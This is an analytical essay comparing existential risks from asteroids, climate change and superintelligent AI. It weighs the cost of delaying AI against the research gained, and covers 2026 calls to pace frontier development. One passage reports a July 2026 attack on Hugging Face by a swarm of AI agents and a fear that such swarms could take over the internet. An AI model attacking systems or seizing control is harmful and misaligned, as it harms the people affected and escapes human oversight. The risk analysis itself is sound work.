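Asteroid impact is close to a pure state risk. According to the survey estimates, the annual chance that an undiscovered object more than 140 metres wide hits the Earth is between about 1 in 44,000 and 1 in 32,000. If NASA launched its new telescope a year late, people would face that risk for roughly one more year, but would be no worse off afterwards.

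The risk from superintelligent AI comes mainly when people first build it. If the first system able to overpower humanity is safe, it could help stop later ones that are not. Nobody will be able to try again if that first system is unsafe. But misuse and a gradual loss of control can go on for decades, so AI is partly a state risk too.

The danger from warming grows from year to year rather than staying constant, because carbon dioxide accumulates. UNEP's figures imply that each further year of emissions at the present rate adds about 0.02°C to peak warming, and much of the extra heat would last for centuries. A government that starts looking for asteroids a year late can catch up, but one that starts cutting emissions a year late can do so only by later cutting faster or taking carbon back out of the air.

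### The arithmetic of a year's delay

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, asks whether people would be safer if superintelligent AI arrived a year later. Researchers would have another year to make it safe, but everyone would face the other dangers for another year without its help. He makes four assumptions:

- Superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. McAleese chose this as a value between Ord's 10 per cent, which allows for a serious safety effort, and the 90 per cent or more that he thinks possible with no effort at all.
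- Each year of research lowers that chance by one percentage point, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve.
- The other risks are as large as Ord estimates.
- A safe superintelligent AI would put an end to all of them.

Ord puts total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 per cent a year. A year's delay therefore adds 0.0001 percentage points of natural risk while removing one point of AI risk, a ratio of 1 to 10,000. For asteroids and comets alone, the ratio is 1 to a million. Including nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics raises the added risk to about 0.003 points, still only about 1/300 of the reduction in AI risk.

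Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, make a much bigger difference. McAleese adds up Ord's estimates for them and gets a risk of about 8 per cent per century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if spread evenly.

The second assumption is the weakest, since nobody has measured how fast research reduces AI risk. McAleese calls his figure very uncertain but thinks it is good enough if it is within a factor of ten. The table tests this by comparing smaller gains with the risk added by each year of delay.

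| Fall in AI risk from a year's delay | Natural risks only (0.0001 points) | All state risks (0.003 points) | State risks and new technologies (0.083 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 0.1 points | Wait | Wait | Wait, narrowly |
| 0.01 points | Wait | Wait | Go ahead |
| 0.001 points | Wait | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 0.00001 points | Go ahead | Go ahead | Go ahead |

The conclusion still holds, but only narrowly, if the gain is ten times smaller than McAleese assumes. If the gain is a hundred times smaller, the conclusion depends on whether the other new technologies are counted.

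The table is slightly unfair to waiting. An earlier arrival protects people from other dangers only if the AI turns out to be safe, so they should wait as long as

yearly fall in AI risk ÷ (1 − AI risk) > yearly risk from everything else

At a 50 per cent AI risk, this doubles the left-hand side. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the same two kinds of risk. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

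The new technologies are also mostly transition risks, so their danger won't be spread evenly over the years. If AI speeds up biotechnology, slowing AI would also postpone some of the danger from engineered pathogens. McAleese favours slowing all the dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, though he admits this would take a lot of coordination.

### The case for building it early

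Superintelligent AI that was safe could help people deflect asteroids, avoid wars and counter new weapons. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds a much larger benefit, an end to most disease and ageing. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligent AI, he assumes, their yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone, building it now lengthens the average life when

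(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The other catastrophes add very little to this case. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Asteroid impacts kill an average of 91 people a year, by the 2010 estimate.

Counting deaths also tests McAleese's conclusion more strictly. If superintelligent AI had an even chance of being safe, and a safe one would immediately prevent all 62 million deaths a year, a year's delay would lead to 31 million more deaths on average. Lowering the AI risk by one percentage point would save 82 million lives. Waiting is still better on McAleese's figures, but only if each year of research lowers the risk by at least 0.4 percentage points.

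Bostrom also models the case where safety research takes time, and finds that the best delay before launch is usually less than ten years. Launching early makes more sense if the research progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very quickly, because the work is soon done. He expects researchers to learn most once they have the system to study, so he would move quickly to that point and then pause, often for months or a few years.

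Bostrom's answer changes if future generations count, since most of them lose nothing by a delay. His 2003 work shows that very long delays can then be worthwhile. The interests of people alive today also differ, since the old and the sick gain most from speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's newer paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In Binder's model, people who care only about their own survival should accept a bigger gamble than humanity as a whole should, which is a concern because some of them may be in charge of the decision.

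### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They think the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They want the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask for a pause. Their reason is that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). A person who expects superintelligent AI in 2060 could have signed too, because an option can be worth having even if nobody uses it.

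Governments can already hold up individual AI products. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. Keeping a model from customers does not necessarily slow research on the next one.

Anthropic's chief executive made a stronger claim about urgency in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He also points to the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He believes that an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk, but that a slowdown made little sense in 2023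 because researchers could not learn much from the weaker models of the time. If he is right, the yearly gain from delay is much higher now than when McAleese did his calculation.

Amodei gives no number for that gain. If two years of extra work halved a 3 per cent risk, the gain would be 0.75 points a year, nine times the 0.083 points in the table. If halving it took ten years, the gain would be 0.15 points a year, less than twice the table's figure. Halving the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent in two years would gain only 0.095 points a year, slightly more than the table's figure, but this compares their low estimate for AI with Ord's high ones for everything else. Their separate estimates for the other causes come to about 0.09 per cent by 2100, or 0.001 points a year, so on their own figures waiting is clearly better.

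Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that includes limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, but he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have nearly that long a lead over China, so he thinks the two countries probably need a deal, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to help secure it.

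These judgements come from insiders with interests of their own. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei's call, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company can gain if people believe its product is about to become extremely powerful, but it can also lose by admitting that the product is dangerous, so the motive does not settle whether the claim is true.

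Other forecasters have expected advanced AI to take much longer. McAleese cites a 2016 survey in which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI within about 50 years. The superforecasters of 2022, who underestimated AI's later progress, placed most of the extinction risk after 2050. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says transformative AI is probably a decade away, but he argues for "broad timelines", which spread the probability over a wide range of dates. He considers it a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

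Uncertainty about timing affects the three risks differently, as the example of a donor who waits 15 years before spending anything shows. If surveys have found 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, the chance that one of the undiscovered 5 per cent hits during the wait is about 1 in 850,000. Fifteen years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate would add about 0.3°C to peak warming. If superintelligent AI has an even chance of arriving within those 15 years, money saved for making it safe is as likely as not to come too late. AI safety can therefore deserve money sooner than the size of the risk alone would justify, even for a donor who thinks superintelligence will probably take decades.

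### How AI and climate change make other dangers worse

Ord calls something a risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that even systems far short of human-level AI are risk factors. An AI arms race between nuclear powers could end in a first strike. AI could help someone design a pathogen, and recommendation systems that spread false claims could make it harder for voters to agree on climate policy. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect AI to affect the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids only by generally weakening governments' ability to respond.

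They describe ways AI could increase these risks but do not estimate by how much. The increases could still matter. If AI raised Ord's 1 in 1,000 risk from nuclear war by half, the increase would be 0.05 percentage points, or 500 times his estimate for asteroids and comets.

Climate change may work in a similar way, as Torres argued, by weakening the cooperation that AI safety and asteroid defence need. McAleese adds that people suffering from severe warming might be desperate enough to try a risky technology that promised to help. Neither estimates the size of the effect, which depends on timing. UNEP currently projects roughly 0.2°C of warming in the next decade. If superintelligent AI arrives within ten years, climate policy will have had little time to change the conditions in which people build it. The link matters far more if such AI takes until 2070.

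AI also adds to warming through its demand for electricity. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite a figure of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training one language model, but that dates from around 2020, when models were much smaller. A data centre that constantly draws one gigawatt uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours a year. If it ran on gas-fired power, which emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 3.5 million tonnes a year. By this rough calculation, a hundred such centres would add a little under 1 per cent to the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

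That would be a setback for climate policy, and at Bressler's rate each year of those emissions would cause about 79,000 deaths by 2100. But AI could offset them by helping to cut other emissions by 1 per cent, for example by making power grids and factories more efficient. Oil companies can also use AI to find more oil, so it could raise or lower emissions overall. Using AI to sort telescope images in asteroid searches takes far less computing and adds almost nothing to emissions.

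### The deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a system able to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it. The danger grows with the strength of the system. If we ignore gravity, the number of asteroids that pass within a given distance of the Earth's centre rises with the square of that distance. For each asteroid on course to hit the Earth, three others would miss but pass within two Earth radii of its centre. A system that can shift an asteroid's path by one radius could, in principle, make any of those three hit. A system that can shift it by ten radii could do the same with any of about 120.

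An attacker would have to aim the asteroid very precisely and probably start years in advance. Astronomers in other countries would be watching, and those countries could try to push it back. States that want to destroy a city already have faster ways to do it. But the natural risk is so small that even unlikely misuse could outweigh the benefit of a deflection system. A system that halved the 1 in 1,000,000 risk Ord estimates would do more harm than good if it created more than a 1 in 2,000,000 chance per century of a deliberate impact on that scale.

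This is a good reason to catalogue asteroids and comets first, and to build a powerful deflector only if astronomers find one that must be deflected. Long-period comets are the difficult case, because a few months' warning would leave no time to build a deflector.

### Ranking risks that are linked

Liu, Lauta and Maas argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that interacting disasters can be as deadly as a single event that kills everyone, and potentially more likely. A ranking that gives each hazard its own probability has no obvious way to include them. RAND also found that hazards can worsen one another, and Martin and Pindyck showed that the value of averting one catastrophe depends on which others society averts.

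An invented example shows how this affects the ranking. Suppose that AI alone has a 3 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, warming alone has a 0.1 per cent chance, and there is a further 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that needs both, such as a conflict over food and water in which rival states rush out unsafe AI. The total risk is then 3.6 per cent. Removing the risk from AI would lower it by 3.5 percentage points, and removing the risk from warming would lower it by 0.6. These reductions add up to 4.1 points, more than the total risk, because each includes the shared catastrophe.

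AI's lead falls from a factor of 30 to a factor of 6, but the order stays the same because the shared part adds the same amount to both risks. For warming to overtake AI in this example, it would have to add more than 2.9 percentage points through dangers that do not involve AI, such as nuclear war or disease. If the risk from AI alone were 0.38 per cent, more than 0.28 points would be enough. Asteroids stay last in either case, because even if society were weakened enough to double its impact risk, that risk would be only 1 in 500,000 per century.

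Links between the risks can change where additional money should go even when they don't change the ranking. Either a stable climate or safe AI would prevent a catastrophe that depends on both risks, so a donor who wants to prevent it should fund whichever is cheaper to achieve.
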